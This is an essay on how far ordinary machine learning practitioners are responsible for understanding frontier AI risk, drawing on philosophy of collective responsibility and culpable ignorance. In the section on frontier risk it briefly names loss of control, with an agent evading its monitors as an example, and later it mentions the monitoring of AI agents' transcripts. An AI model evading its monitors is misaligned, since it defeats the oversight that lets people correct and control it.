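# What Ordinary Machine Learning Practitioners Should Be Expected to Know About Risk

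## Who is an ordinary practitioner, and what is being asked of them?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Machine learning practitioners are the people who build, adapt, test or maintain these programs. Thousands of them work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many others adapt finished models for hospitals, banks or schools.

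Researchers and governments worry that machine learning models could cause harm on a very large scale, and the companies that build them employ specialists to study the problem. Most practitioners do other work, such as cleaning data, making code run faster or finding out why a test failed. An ordinary practitioner is someone who builds, adapts, tests or maintains machine learning systems and is neither a safety specialist nor a senior decision-maker. How much should they understand about the large-scale harms their work might contribute to, and who is responsible for making sure they do? Civil engineers and makers of medical devices have had to answer similar questions about their own work.

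### Making a model, and who does what

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, divides the making and running of a model into six stages. The stages overlap in practice, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

Developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, and data workers clean, sort and label them. An engineer at this stage might write the filter that removes duplicate pages, or the one that removes text containing dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) when the model gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Infrastructure engineers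 keep the chips running, and others speed up the training code. At this scale, a speedup of a few per cent saves a lot of money, so a person could work only on speed for years and hardly ever look at what the model writes.

Post-training turns the raw model into something useful. People write sample answers and rate the model's outputs, researchers set up rewards for the outputs they want, and evaluation engineers run tests until the results meet the specification. Testers called red-teamers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Product engineers then add a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such parts. At release, the company can keep the weights, or trained parameters, on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and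 modify. After release, operations staff and analysts watch how people use the system and push out updates.

Work on a model can continue outside the company that built it. A data scientist at a hospital may download an open-weight model and train it further on a large collection of X-rays and scans, a step known as fine-tuning. They have probably never met anyone who built the model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a 2025 analysis of who has a stake in AI supply chains, treats a base model plus data from one specialist field as about the simplest chain. It also notes that the people along such chains often get little documentation of what their part depends on. Longer chains are common, and *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives an example of a product with at least four contributing parties, not counting whoever supplied the computing power or the original datasets.

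Even within one company, model development is divided into many small tasks. To measure how much of its research AI was doing, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records. It sorted them into 542 groups at various levels, 378 of them at the finest level of detail, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A person doing one of these narrow technical tasks may not see how it affects the whole system.

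### Frontier risk, systemic harm and many hands

Frontier risk is the chance that the most capable models cause very large harm. It has three main kinds:

- Misuse is deliberate harm by a person with a model's help, as when a criminal uses one to plan a cyberattack.
- Malfunction is harm that nobody intended, from a system that fails or behaves in an unexpected way.
- Loss of control is the case in which people can no longer oversee, correct or shut down an AI system.

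The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies loss of control as a type of malfunction. It should be listed separately because the practitioners whose work affects it may not be the ones whose work affects other malfunctions. A bug in a billing chatbot and an agent that evades its monitors have little in common as engineering problems.

The same report's category of "systemic risks" covers the effects of widespread use on society and the economy. Systemic harm, in the sense that matters for responsibility, is different because it comes from many people and parts working in combination, not from one identifiable fault. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how a risk in an AI supply chain can arise from the way several firms' technologies interact, without any single firm's decision causing it, and stay hidden until somebody uses the finished system.

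The standard example from computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists what went wrong: software errors, a badly designed interface, inadequate testing, an inflated reputation for reliability, and poor follow-up on accident reports. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Any one person's lapse might not have killed anyone without the other failures, and Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the case, concluded that it was hard to blame a single person.

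Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* traces the phrase to Dennis Thompson, who was writing about government, where so many officials shape a policy that nobody can say whose it was. The problem can be backward-looking, when something has gone wrong and nobody can find the person responsible, or forward-looking, when a group needs to get something done and the job belongs to no one in particular. The forward-looking form is arguably more pressing for frontier risk, since the largest harms haven't happened yet and blame would come too late to be of much use.

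Some evidence suggests that the structure of the work makes this worse. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews by Widder and Nafus (2023) with engineers who worked on AI components, and concludes that modular work can dilute responsibility, because people answer for the piece they directly control and may overlook harm elsewhere in the chain. Distance also contributes, since the designers of an automated decision system rarely see how it affects the people it is used to judge, and the effects may come years later (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This doesn't show that nobody is responsible. Many people around the Therac-25, for example, could have acted differently. Philosophers have long disputed whether playing a very small part in a large harm creates any duty at all.

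### Four senses of "responsible"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "responsibility". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of it, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened, though not necessarily the main one. The test is whether the person's action was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. This is a low bar, and much of a developer's technical staff might meet it for a harm done by a large model. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Legal liability means being open to punishment or to a demand for compensation. Moral responsibility means that the person helped cause the outcome, could have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen it. Blame also requires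 that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe each other.

These senses of responsibility can concern the past or the future. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, blameworthy or liable for something that has happened, while forward-looking responsibility means having a duty to ensure that something does or doesn't happen. Liability is always backward-looking because it requires a harm to have occurred, and role responsibility is mostly forward-looking. Legal and moral responsibility can be either, since both include duties beforehand and liability or blame afterwards.

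Suppose an engineer at a model developer writes a script that deletes near-identical images from the training data. The script accidentally deletes most of the images of one rare fracture. Two years later, a hospital data scientist fine-tunes the model to read X-rays but skips testing it on the hospital's own patients, which her job requires. The system misses a fracture, and the patient is left with a permanent limp.

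The engineer is a cause of that. He had no role in the hospital, though, and if he couldn't have foreseen this use, he isn't to blame for it either. The data scientist had a role responsibility from the day she took the job, before any patient was harmed, and she may be to blame for failing to meet it. As her employer, the hospital may have to pay compensation for her negligence even if no manager did anything wrong, which is liability without personal fault. Perhaps a colleague noticed odd results and kept quiet. Checking the system wasn't his job, and a court might well not hold him liable, but most people would think he should have spoken up.

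Porter and colleagues add that causing a harm is necessary for moral responsibility and for legal liability, but not sufficient for either. This is easy to forget when something terrible has happened. If a practitioner helped build the system involved, that is a reason to ask whether they are responsible, but it doesn't settle the question.

### Knowing, doing and making sure

People arguing about practitioners tend to conflate three questions: what practitioners should know about risk, what they should do about it, and who should make sure they know and do these things.

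The hospital data scientist shows why it helps to separate these. Perhaps she ought to know how the developer tested the model before publishing it. She wouldn't necessarily have to refuse to use a model that had little testing; it might be enough to tell the hospital's safety lead and run more checks. She may also have no way of finding out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that knowledge of risks stays within individual firms in a supply chain, most likely because of commercial confidentiality, and that a firm may not even realise it has created a risk. If the developer has published nothing, telling her to know more achieves nothing, and the burden moves to the developer, the hospital that chose the model, or a regulator. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, which seems a sensible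 starting point for individuals as well as firms.

A duty to know something is a role responsibility, so the tests for a fair role apply to it. Porter and colleagues offer four. Whoever assigns the duty should state it clearly. It should suit the context, with effort in proportion to the need. The person must be able to carry it out with the support available, and it should not clash with their other duties. Their example of a clash is an engineer ordered to deliver on time when that means delivering something unsafe. "Every engineer should understand the risks of AI" fails the first test, because no one could say when an engineer had complied. "Whoever maintains the filter for dangerous text should know what it is there to stop, and whom to tell when it breaks" is a much clearer duty and a far smaller demand.

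Who should make sure that practitioners understand risk depends partly on what kind of thing can be responsible. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Mark Coeckelbergh distinguishes two meanings of collective responsibility. It can mean that each member of a group has a share of the responsibility, or that the group itself, such as a company, is responsible. Coeckelbergh regards the second as much more controversial as a moral claim, though the law routinely holds companies liable. In practice, the first meaning implies that employees should inform themselves about risk, and the second that their employer should train them.

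### When the model writes the code

Everything so far assumes that practitioners do the work themselves, which is no longer a good description of one frontier company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. By September, Claude made over 90% of code contributions, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, as reported by Montoro (2026) in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. The prospectus also says that engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing code line by line.

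Claude also helps generate and process training data, run evaluations and carry out safety audits, which covers several of the jobs described above. It can also speed up training code, which is some engineers' job. In April 2026, in a standing test on code that trains a small model, Claude Mythos Preview made the program run about 52 times faster. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. By an index that Anthropic introduced in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises.

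The 90% figure needs careful reading because, as Montoro points out, Anthropic didn't say what counts as a "contribution" (it could be a line, an edit or a bundle of changes) or how much of the code goes into use without human revision. Output per engineer was 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 by one Anthropic measure, and over 45 times in the third quarter by another. Some of that increase may come from a difference in counting, but the upward trend isn't in doubt.

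Software that writes 90% of the code does not therefore bear 90% of the responsibility. According to Porter and colleagues, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it can't hold moral or legal duties, so any inquiry must extend to the people and institutions behind it. The engineer who set the goal and approved the change is still a contributor because they helped cause the result.

Engineers who approve many times as much code as they once wrote can't know it the way they knew functions they wrote line by line. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up, and an automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes before they merge. One employee said of the days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Human review of the company's AI agents is also limited. IT之家 reports that after-the-fact monitoring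 flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further look, and that roughly the top 50 go to a human.

This could leave the reviewer blamed for a process that no reviewer could really have checked. There is a precedent in self-driving cars. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, and only the safety driver was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. The driver had been negligent, but Porter and colleagues still count the case as an example of a wider pattern in which the nearest person is held liable for a whole system's failure. A duty to review code faster than anyone can read it would fail their test that a duty be achievable.

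However, engineers now see more of the work as a whole. At Anthropic, new employees used to start with jobs like fixing a broken export button, and only senior people decided what was worth building. If Claude fixes the button, choosing goals and judging results make up more of the work left for people. It is then less reasonable to expect an ordinary practitioner to know every line of code, but more reasonable to expect them to know what the work is for and what could go wrong with it. On this view, a contributor is anyone who sets the goal, supplies the material, approves the result or could have stopped it, regardless of who or what wrote the code. It is uncertain how far this applies outside the frontier companies. Anthropic describes itself as one of the heaviest users of its own technology, and a two-person data team at a hospital may work quite differently.

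## When does a small part in a large harm bring a duty to know about it?

An engineer who removes duplicate pages from a training set has some influence on what the finished model does, though probably very little. To argue from this that she ought to understand the model's risks, one has to show that her contribution matters morally despite its size, and that other people can fairly expect her to remedy her ignorance. Philosophers dispute both claims.

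The two steps correspond to two familiar kinds of excuse. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, noted that people usually respond to a government failure by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson thought both responses distort responsibility, and proposed asking whether each individual helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely. People tend to excuse themselves on causation by saying that their part made no difference or that someone else would have done it anyway, and on knowledge by saying that they had no idea.

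### Harms too small to notice

In a 1975 paper, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred people go hungry. The bandits later begin to have moral doubts about this, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. Each bandit can now claim to have harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go exactly as hungry as before.

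The best-known form of the puzzle is the harmless torturers, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, who start the day in mild pain. Each victim is attached to a pain machine with a thousand notches, and each torturer turns up every machine by one notch. By the end all the victims are in agony, though no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

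Hardly anyone thinks the torturers are innocent, but it is hard to say what each of them did wrong. As a step towards an answer, Parfit argues that people can benefit or suffer by amounts they can't perceive. He uses a case adapted from Glover, in which a thousand wounded men lie desperately thirsty in the desert and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a shared cart. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. If thirst couldn't ease by an unnoticeable amount, then after the first hundred pints, each further pint would help nobody. A man who drank a whole pint would then be no better off than one who drank a tenth of a pint, which is absurd.

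He also argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone changes nothing. He limits the group responsible to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that it doesn't include everyone. For example, a poisoner's victim would have lived if the poisoner and Fred Astaire had both acted differently, but Astaire isn't part of the group because the poisoner could have prevented the death alone.

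This definition is hard to apply to a company. If any 950 of its 1,000 staff could have built the same model, there are many smallest groups, and each employee belongs to some but not others. Parfit saw the same problem in a rescue that needs four people and gets five, and admitted that his definition needed an addition to deal with it.

Frontier risk is an easier case than the torturers in one respect, because the victims of a disaster would certainly notice it. But each contributor has only a tiny effect on the chance of a disaster. Parfit treats ignoring small chances as a separate mistake in moral arithmetic. He considers it less excusable than ignoring imperceptible effects, because it is at least plausible that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but not that a very small chance is no chance. He grants that it may make no sense for a nuclear engineer to worry about a one-in-a-million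 chance of killing one person, but most of us think the engineer should consider the same chance of killing a million people. Small chances also add up when people take them often. If each of a thousand reactor components had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, the operators would run that risk a million times in under three years.

Galvin and Harris (2014) reject this kind of reasoning for individuals. They argue that neither expected harm nor people's rights can ground a duty on one person in a collective problem such as climate change, where a single car ride does nothing by itself. The objection has some force for drivers. Robichaud's *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* (2016) cites David Frame's calculation that someone in a wealthy country emits over 800 tons of carbon dioxide in a lifetime, which warms the planet by about half a billionth of a degree.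 But there are more than a billion drivers, while a frontier developer's technical staff may number in the hundreds or thousands, and each of them spends most of the working week on the same product. Even if drivers have no such duty, each staff member's contribution makes up a far larger share of the total than a driver's does.

### One share in a thousand

In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 employees whose combined work raises the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. The expected number of deaths from their work is 1,000, or one per employee if divided equally. Each employee has then added a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, the same chance that Parfit's nuclear engineer ought to think about.

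The figure of "one death each" doesn't settle how much each person is to blame, partly because the shares aren't equal. Whoever decides to release the model contributes far more than whoever fixes its billing page, and people who test it for dangerous behaviour presumably lower the risk. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, a reprint of the earlier essay, Thompson (2004) adds that one official can be more responsible than another even if fault doesn't divide into proportionate shares, as it may when a court apportions compensation.

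The multiplication may also be less trustworthy when the probability is minute. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, does a similar sum for the release of a new model, where a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström, a mathematician who thinks the actual risk is far higher, would give that figure very serious weight but won't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists have never agreed on how to weigh a minute probability of an enormous loss. The company's overall risk of one in a thousand is some way above the range where this problem arises. An individual employee's one in a million is closer to that range, which is a reason to think about the risk as something the staff create together.

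The calculation also covers only one release. Häggström points out that a company that accepts a 2% risk for one model would presumably accept it for the next. He adds that after a few dozen such releases, the disaster is more likely than not to have happened. With the lower figure in the example, ten releases would bring the total risk to about 1%, and someone who stays for all ten has a part in each.

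### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Suppose one of the thousand leaves over safety, as some people at AI companies have. The company has a 95% chance of replacing her with someone who does the same work in the same way. Her leaving averts one expected death only in the other 5% of cases, or 0.05 of a death on average. Even that estimate is too high if her job was to find faults in the model, because leaving the job unfilled would increase the expected harm.

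An example from Parfit shows why her equal share is the wrong number to use here. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own, in which case a fifth person will take your place on the platform. If each rescuer is credited with an equal share, you would save 25 people at the mine, so you should stay. But your decision should depend on the difference you make, and staying would let the ten die without saving any more miners.

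Being replaceable weakens a practitioner's case for quitting, but it is much less useful as a defence afterwards. Thompson (2017) observes in *Designing Responsibility* that this excuse is more common in organisations than in private life because people in organisations are interchangeable, so it is more often true there. But if it clears the practitioner, it also clears her replacement and everyone who might follow, which leaves nobody responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, supposing nobody else had been ready to do the same. Häggström similarly argues that when AI companies race because their rivals will, this may explain their behaviour without excusing it.

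Replaceability weakens the case for leaving the job, but not the case for understanding its risks. If she leaves, her replacement may well do the job much as she would have. Learning about the risk can change how she does the job herself, and nobody else will supply that understanding if she doesn't, so the 95% doesn't apply. If knowing what could go wrong lets her remove a tenth of her share of the risk, that averts 0.1 of an expected death, twice what leaving would. Removing a twentieth would avert as much as leaving.

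But the counterpart to the excuse is that somebody else may catch the same problem. If colleagues would have spotted four-fifths of whatever she spots, her 0.1 falls to 0.02, and leaving is again the better option. The overlap depends on the company and the task, so nobody can assume it without checking, and if everyone assumes that colleagues will catch the problems, nobody will look for them. Even a careful engineer can't remove all of the risk, because some of it comes from the decision to build the model at all, and cleaning the data well doesn't reduce that part.

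### Taking part without making a difference

Some philosophers put less weight on the difference each person makes. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden in his 2000 book on complicity. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would still have been destroyed if any one crew had stayed home. Kutz holds each airman accountable whether or not he was replaceable, because each intentionally did his part in what they were doing together.

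The view's implications for people who build AI models are less clear. The airmen were trying to destroy a city, whereas nobody on an AI company's staff is trying to cause a disaster. Hormio, in *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting*, describes how Kutz treats unintended harm. When a man lets his cat out, a wasp flies in and stings his guest. The man isn't at fault, but he should still show sorrow and offer comfort, because he let the wasp in. Hormio extends this to harms that follow directly from what people do together, for which those involved owe an acknowledgement, such as an apology or compensation. Because this duty arises after the harm, it only indirectly supports a duty to learn about the risk beforehand. It also barely applies to the hospital data scientist who downloads an open-weight model, because she never joined the developer's project.

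Iris Marion Young's social connection model applies to the ordinary practitioner. Young, a political philosopher, was thinking about people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. They break no rule and intend no harm, but their purchases help sustain a system that treats garment workers unjustly. Young argued that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, though she didn't think they should be blamed. How much each person should do, she thought, depends on their power to affect the structure, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can act together.

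An AI engineer would score higher than a shopper on most of Young's four considerations, because she has some influence over the work, earns well from it and has colleagues to act with. But Young was concerned with injustices that were already happening and that anyone could investigate, whereas an AI disaster may never occur. Her considerations also leave a good deal to each person's judgement, so it would be hard to derive from them what a data engineer should read.

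### When responsibility falls between people

In their 2015 book, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ibo van de Poel and colleagues say the problem of many hands occurs when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any individual in it responsible. In an earlier paper, they describe this as a gap in the distribution of responsibility, and say that whether it is morally troubling depends on why we are distributing responsibility. A gap may be acceptable when we want to assign blame fairly, because perhaps nobody deserved any, but when we want to prevent the next accident, it means nobody is working to prevent it.

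Their main example is climate change. Millions of people each contribute a tiny amount, so "nobody is (in some sense) responsible for climate change", according to a line from the earlier paper quoted in an E-International Relations article. The article rejects this reasoning, partly on the ground that it leads to paralysis. That worry seems fair, but the qualifier "in some sense" matters, because even if no single driver is to blame for climate change, people may still have a duty to do something about it.

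A responsibility gap may also be smaller than it looks. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which several people are responsible for different features of it. The Therac-25 deaths look more like fragmented responsibility than a void, since different people contributed to different failures. Thompson's practical advice is to describe the outcome more precisely. Even if nobody is responsible for "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", somebody was responsible for skipping the usual precautions when drilling the well.

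Neelke Doorn, who also worked on the 2015 book, compares three ways to decide who should receive a duty that currently belongs to no one, using the development of a new sewage treatment technology as her test case. The first assigns responsibility to whoever deserves it because of what they did, knew and could control. The second puts the rights of the people exposed to harm first. The third gives the duty to whoever can best bring about a good result. Doorn found that effectiveness and fairness conflict. The third approach did most to get problems solved, but it isn't enough on its own, because people also care whether an assignment is fair.

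In AI, the engineer who happens to understand an obscure part of the training code may be the person best able to spot a danger there, though she never asked to be responsible for it. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that being best placed to do something doesn't settle whether one should do it, even if only consequences matter, because the same person may have something more valuable to do with the time.

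### When ignorance is an excuse

The argument so far supports the modest conclusion that a small part in a large risk can matter, especially where a person could do the work more safely without giving up much. But Parfit's principle for group action applies only to people who know the relevant facts and believe that enough others will act too. Someone who knows nothing about the risk would seem to be excused, which could give people a reason to stay ignorant.

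The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the usual view of when ignorance is an excuse. John, who works at a fitness centre, presses a button that he takes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John couldn't have known, he has an excuse. But if he didn't know because he threw away the operating booklet unread on his first day, or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers think his ignorance doesn't fully excuse him. In a 1983 paper, the philosopher Holly Smith called the earlier lapse a benighting act, something a person does or fails to do that leaves them unable to see that a later act is wrong.

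Hormio applies Smith's three kinds of benighting act to Sharon, a sales representative who sells a retailer a batch of toasters with loose wires. Sharon may have failed to investigate, for example by not reading a memo about the factory. She may have put an obstacle in her own way by never learning to read properly and hiding this from everyone at work. Or she may have failed to draw an inference. A colleague once mentioned trouble at a new factory, her manager later told her that the toasters came from a new supplier, and she didn't connect the two.

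The failure of inference is perhaps the most relevant to people doing narrow work on AI, who may hear many fragments without anyone telling them how the fragments fit together. Smith, however, requires that the later wrong be among the known risks of the earlier lapse. Someone who skips a briefing on dangerous training data knows roughly what they might miss, but the engineer whose script deleted images of a rare fracture had no such warning unless somebody had told him that rare images were worth protecting.

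In later work that Hormio cites, Smith also holds that people are to blame for the earlier lapse, not for what they then do in ignorance. If that is right, two engineers who skip the same briefing for the same reason are equally to blame, even if only one of them later causes harm.

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen take this argument much further. If John is to blame for pressing the button only because he is to blame for not knowing what it did, we have to ask whether he is to blame for throwing away the booklet. They argue that he is to blame for that only if he knew at the time that he shouldn't do it. If he didn't know that either, we have to look for an earlier lapse that explains why, and keep looking until we find a moment when he did something he consciously believed was wrong. Such moments are rare, and very hard for anyone else to identify. Few engineers, for example, have ever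 skipped a briefing while believing that, all things considered, they ought to go. On this view, most people who do harm in ignorance aren't to blame for it.

Most philosophers think this argument must go wrong somewhere, but they disagree about where. Some deny that the belief has to be conscious at the time. William FitzPatrick holds that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from their own vices, such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity, if they could reasonably have been expected to do better. His example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who sincerely thinks his methods are fair. Neil Levy replies that Mr. Potter, given what he believes, has no reason to question himself, so it isn't reasonable to expect him to.

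Alexander Guerrero's reply matters more for practitioners. He argues that someone who isn't sure whether an act is permissible, and who realises that it might do serious harm, can be to blame for going ahead even if they don't believe it is wrong, because there is a moral reason to hold back when the harm is uncertain. This probably applies to much of the staff of a frontier company. Their chief executives have talked publicly about AI causing human extinction, and Häggström notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement about it in May 2023. An employee can think the statement was mistaken but would find it hard to claim never to have come across the idea, although the hospital data scientist might be able to.

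Caution alone is a crude guide, because holding back also does harm if AI would cure diseases or protect people from other dangers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction for roughly that reason. An employee who is unsure whether to carry on or stop can find out more before deciding, and the effort is usually far smaller than the harm of choosing wrongly.

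Zimmerman and Rosen's argument, even if correct, is about blame. Rosen accepts that people have obligations to inform themselves, and on this account John should have read the booklet whether or not we can blame him for throwing it away. So people can have a duty to know about risk even when we are very unsure who deserves blame for neglecting it.

### Three ways of not knowing

Robichaud asks how this applies to climate change by comparing three men who each build a house with cheap, inefficient technology. Strat suspects there may be a problem, but he avoids asking his neighbour, a climate scientist, because she might convince him to spend more. Tex has followed the subject for years through news sources that treat climate scientists as frauds, and he would find it very hard to change his mind. Norm could easily find out, but it has never occurred to him to look.

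Robichaud thinks they are sometimes to blame, but "perhaps less often than you think". Leading theories of responsibility imply conflicting answers in the three cases. Steve Vanderheiden makes a simpler proposal, which is to treat such ignorance as negligence if a reasonable person would have known better. He thought people could no longer plausibly plead ignorance after three major scientific assessments of climate change. Robichaud finds the proposal instructive but underdeveloped.

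All three men have counterparts in machine learning. Norm resembles the engineer who has spent years making training code run faster and has never wondered what it trains. Someone is in something like Tex's position if they get all their news about AI risk from people who find the subject ridiculous, or all of it from people who are certain of doom. People like Strat are easy to find in any industry. Hormio, who once worked for a group campaigning on global supply chains, recalls an acquaintance at a multinational company who asked, partly joking, never to hear anything bad about it because she wanted to keep working there.

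Vanderheiden's standard would be harder to apply to AI than to climate change. There is now an international expert review of AI safety, but the experts agree much less about the size of the largest risks than climate scientists do about warming. A reasonable practitioner would know that the size of these risks is unsettled, but it is harder to say what else they would have to believe.

### How much to find out

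The arguments so far suggest a rough test for a duty to inquire, by which is meant an obligation to find out about the possible effects of one's actions before acting. It depends on four things:

- the chance that learning more would change what the person does (*p*)
- the harm that the change would be expected to prevent (*h*)
- the chance that someone else would have prevented it anyway (*r*)
- the cost of learning (*c*)

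Further inquiry is worthwhile as long as *p* × *h* × (1 − *r*) is greater than *c*, with harm and cost measured on the same scale.

An engineer at the invented company could spend two days reading about how her part of the system might fail and talking to the people who use her output. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this changes how she works, that the change would remove a fifth of her one expected death, and that half of the time a colleague would have caught the problem anyway. She would then avert 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 expected deaths. That is a fifth of what leaving would avert, but it takes only two days and she keeps her job. If a hundred engineers did the same, they would avert one expected death with 200 days of work, roughly one person's working year, which is cheap by the usual standards of safety spending.

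The figures are made up, but one result of the test doesn't depend on them. Strat avoids his neighbour because he thinks she might change his mind. That belief means his own *p* is high, and it is the best evidence that he should ask her.

A sceptic could object that experts disagree about *h* by orders of magnitude. Häggström puts the risk of extinction from AI in double-digit percentages, while others regard it as remote. If the company's work carries a hundredth of the risk assumed above, the same ratio of inquiry to risk requires about ten minutes of inquiry instead of two days. So how much an engineer should do depends heavily on the estimate of risk, and a low enough estimate leaves almost no duty.

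It also affects how she should spend the time. People who study AI risk full-time haven't settled how likely a catastrophe is, and she won't in two days. But she may well be able to learn what her own component is for, what happens downstream when it fails, and who would want to know about the failure. That knowledge is far more likely to change what she does at work, and most of it is useful even if the sceptics are right, since components also fail in ordinary ways.

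Another worry is that a duty to inquire has no obvious end. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, points out that it was easier a few generations ago to tell whether one was doing harm, and that everyday choices of food or clothes can now contribute to harms on the other side of the world. It seems lazy not to have looked into any particular one of these, but looking into all of them would leave no time for anything else. Practitioners are in a better position than consumers, because a shopper contributes minutely to thousands of harms through thousands of products, while an engineer spends forty hours a week on one product. If she can research only a few things properly, there is a strong case for including her job. Under the test, she can also stop when another hour of research is unlikely to change anything she would do.

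A more awkward problem is that *p* depends on her employer. If an engineer can't alter her task, question a deadline or reach anyone who can, nothing she learns will change what she does, so by this test she has no duty to learn. It would be perverse if a company could abolish its employees' duty by making them powerless, so the sensible conclusion is that the company has taken on the duty itself.

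Companies can also keep people from learning things that would matter to them. Hormio gives the example of Project Maven, in which Google developed AI for the Pentagon. Many employees were surprised to learn of it, and thousands signed an open letter asking the company to withdraw. Signing a letter is easy, and the people who signed were presumably those who minded most. Still, the letter suggests that *p* was well above zero for many people who hadn't known about the project.

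### Giving the job to someone

The remaining objection is that specialisation exists so that not everyone has to know everything. This is true, and is the best reason for keeping the individual duty small. Hormio accepts that a large organisation has to divide up knowledge as well as work, and that people rely on colleagues to find out what matters and pass it on. Violet, the retailer's buyer, did nothing wrong by believing what Sharon told her about the toasters. Hormio considers dividing up knowledge acceptable if the reasons for it would satisfy an objective outsider.

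But the arrangement can fail even when no individual is at fault. Sharon may have told Violet something false because her company's departments were too separate for the news about the wires to reach her. In that case the benighting act is the organisation's. Hormio doesn't necessarily blame the company for the first accident if nobody deliberately gave it a bad structure, but does blame it if it learns of the problem and doesn't change its lines of communication. In *Collective culpable ignorance*, de Haan similarly argues that it is sometimes unfair to expect any one person to have discovered a fact, but fair to expect the group to have discovered it together. An AI company could easily be in this position. One team might know that a model behaves oddly in long conversations and another that a customer plans to use it for them, while neither has a particular reason to contact the other.

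In a 2017 essay, Thompson proposes that when an organisation fails, investigators should separate individual mistakes from faults in its structure, then name specific people to oversee the structure and either change it or recommend changes. If a similar failure happens again, everyone will know whom to hold responsible, even if many people contributed to it. Thompson calls this prospective design responsibility. It requires new posts dedicated to oversight, because adding oversight to existing job descriptions isn't enough. Thompson admits that this addresses the problem of many hands by adding more people.

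Thompson thinks investigators should hold individuals responsible in the meantime. The 9/11 Commission deliberately avoided judging anyone by name, and a co-chair later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson understands the politics but thinks this choice made the report a poorer guide for later decision-makers.

An overseer of this kind would answer several of the difficulties above. The value of *r*, the chance that someone else catches the problem, would depend on a person with time to look for it instead of on everyone's vague hope. An overseer would also partly answer the complaint by Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, that moralising about individuals' use of AI takes the pressure off corporations and governments. They are writing about people who use AI,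 such as a pop star whose fans objected to a music video, but an employer could also shift responsibility onto its staff by giving them an hour of online training and then calling them informed.

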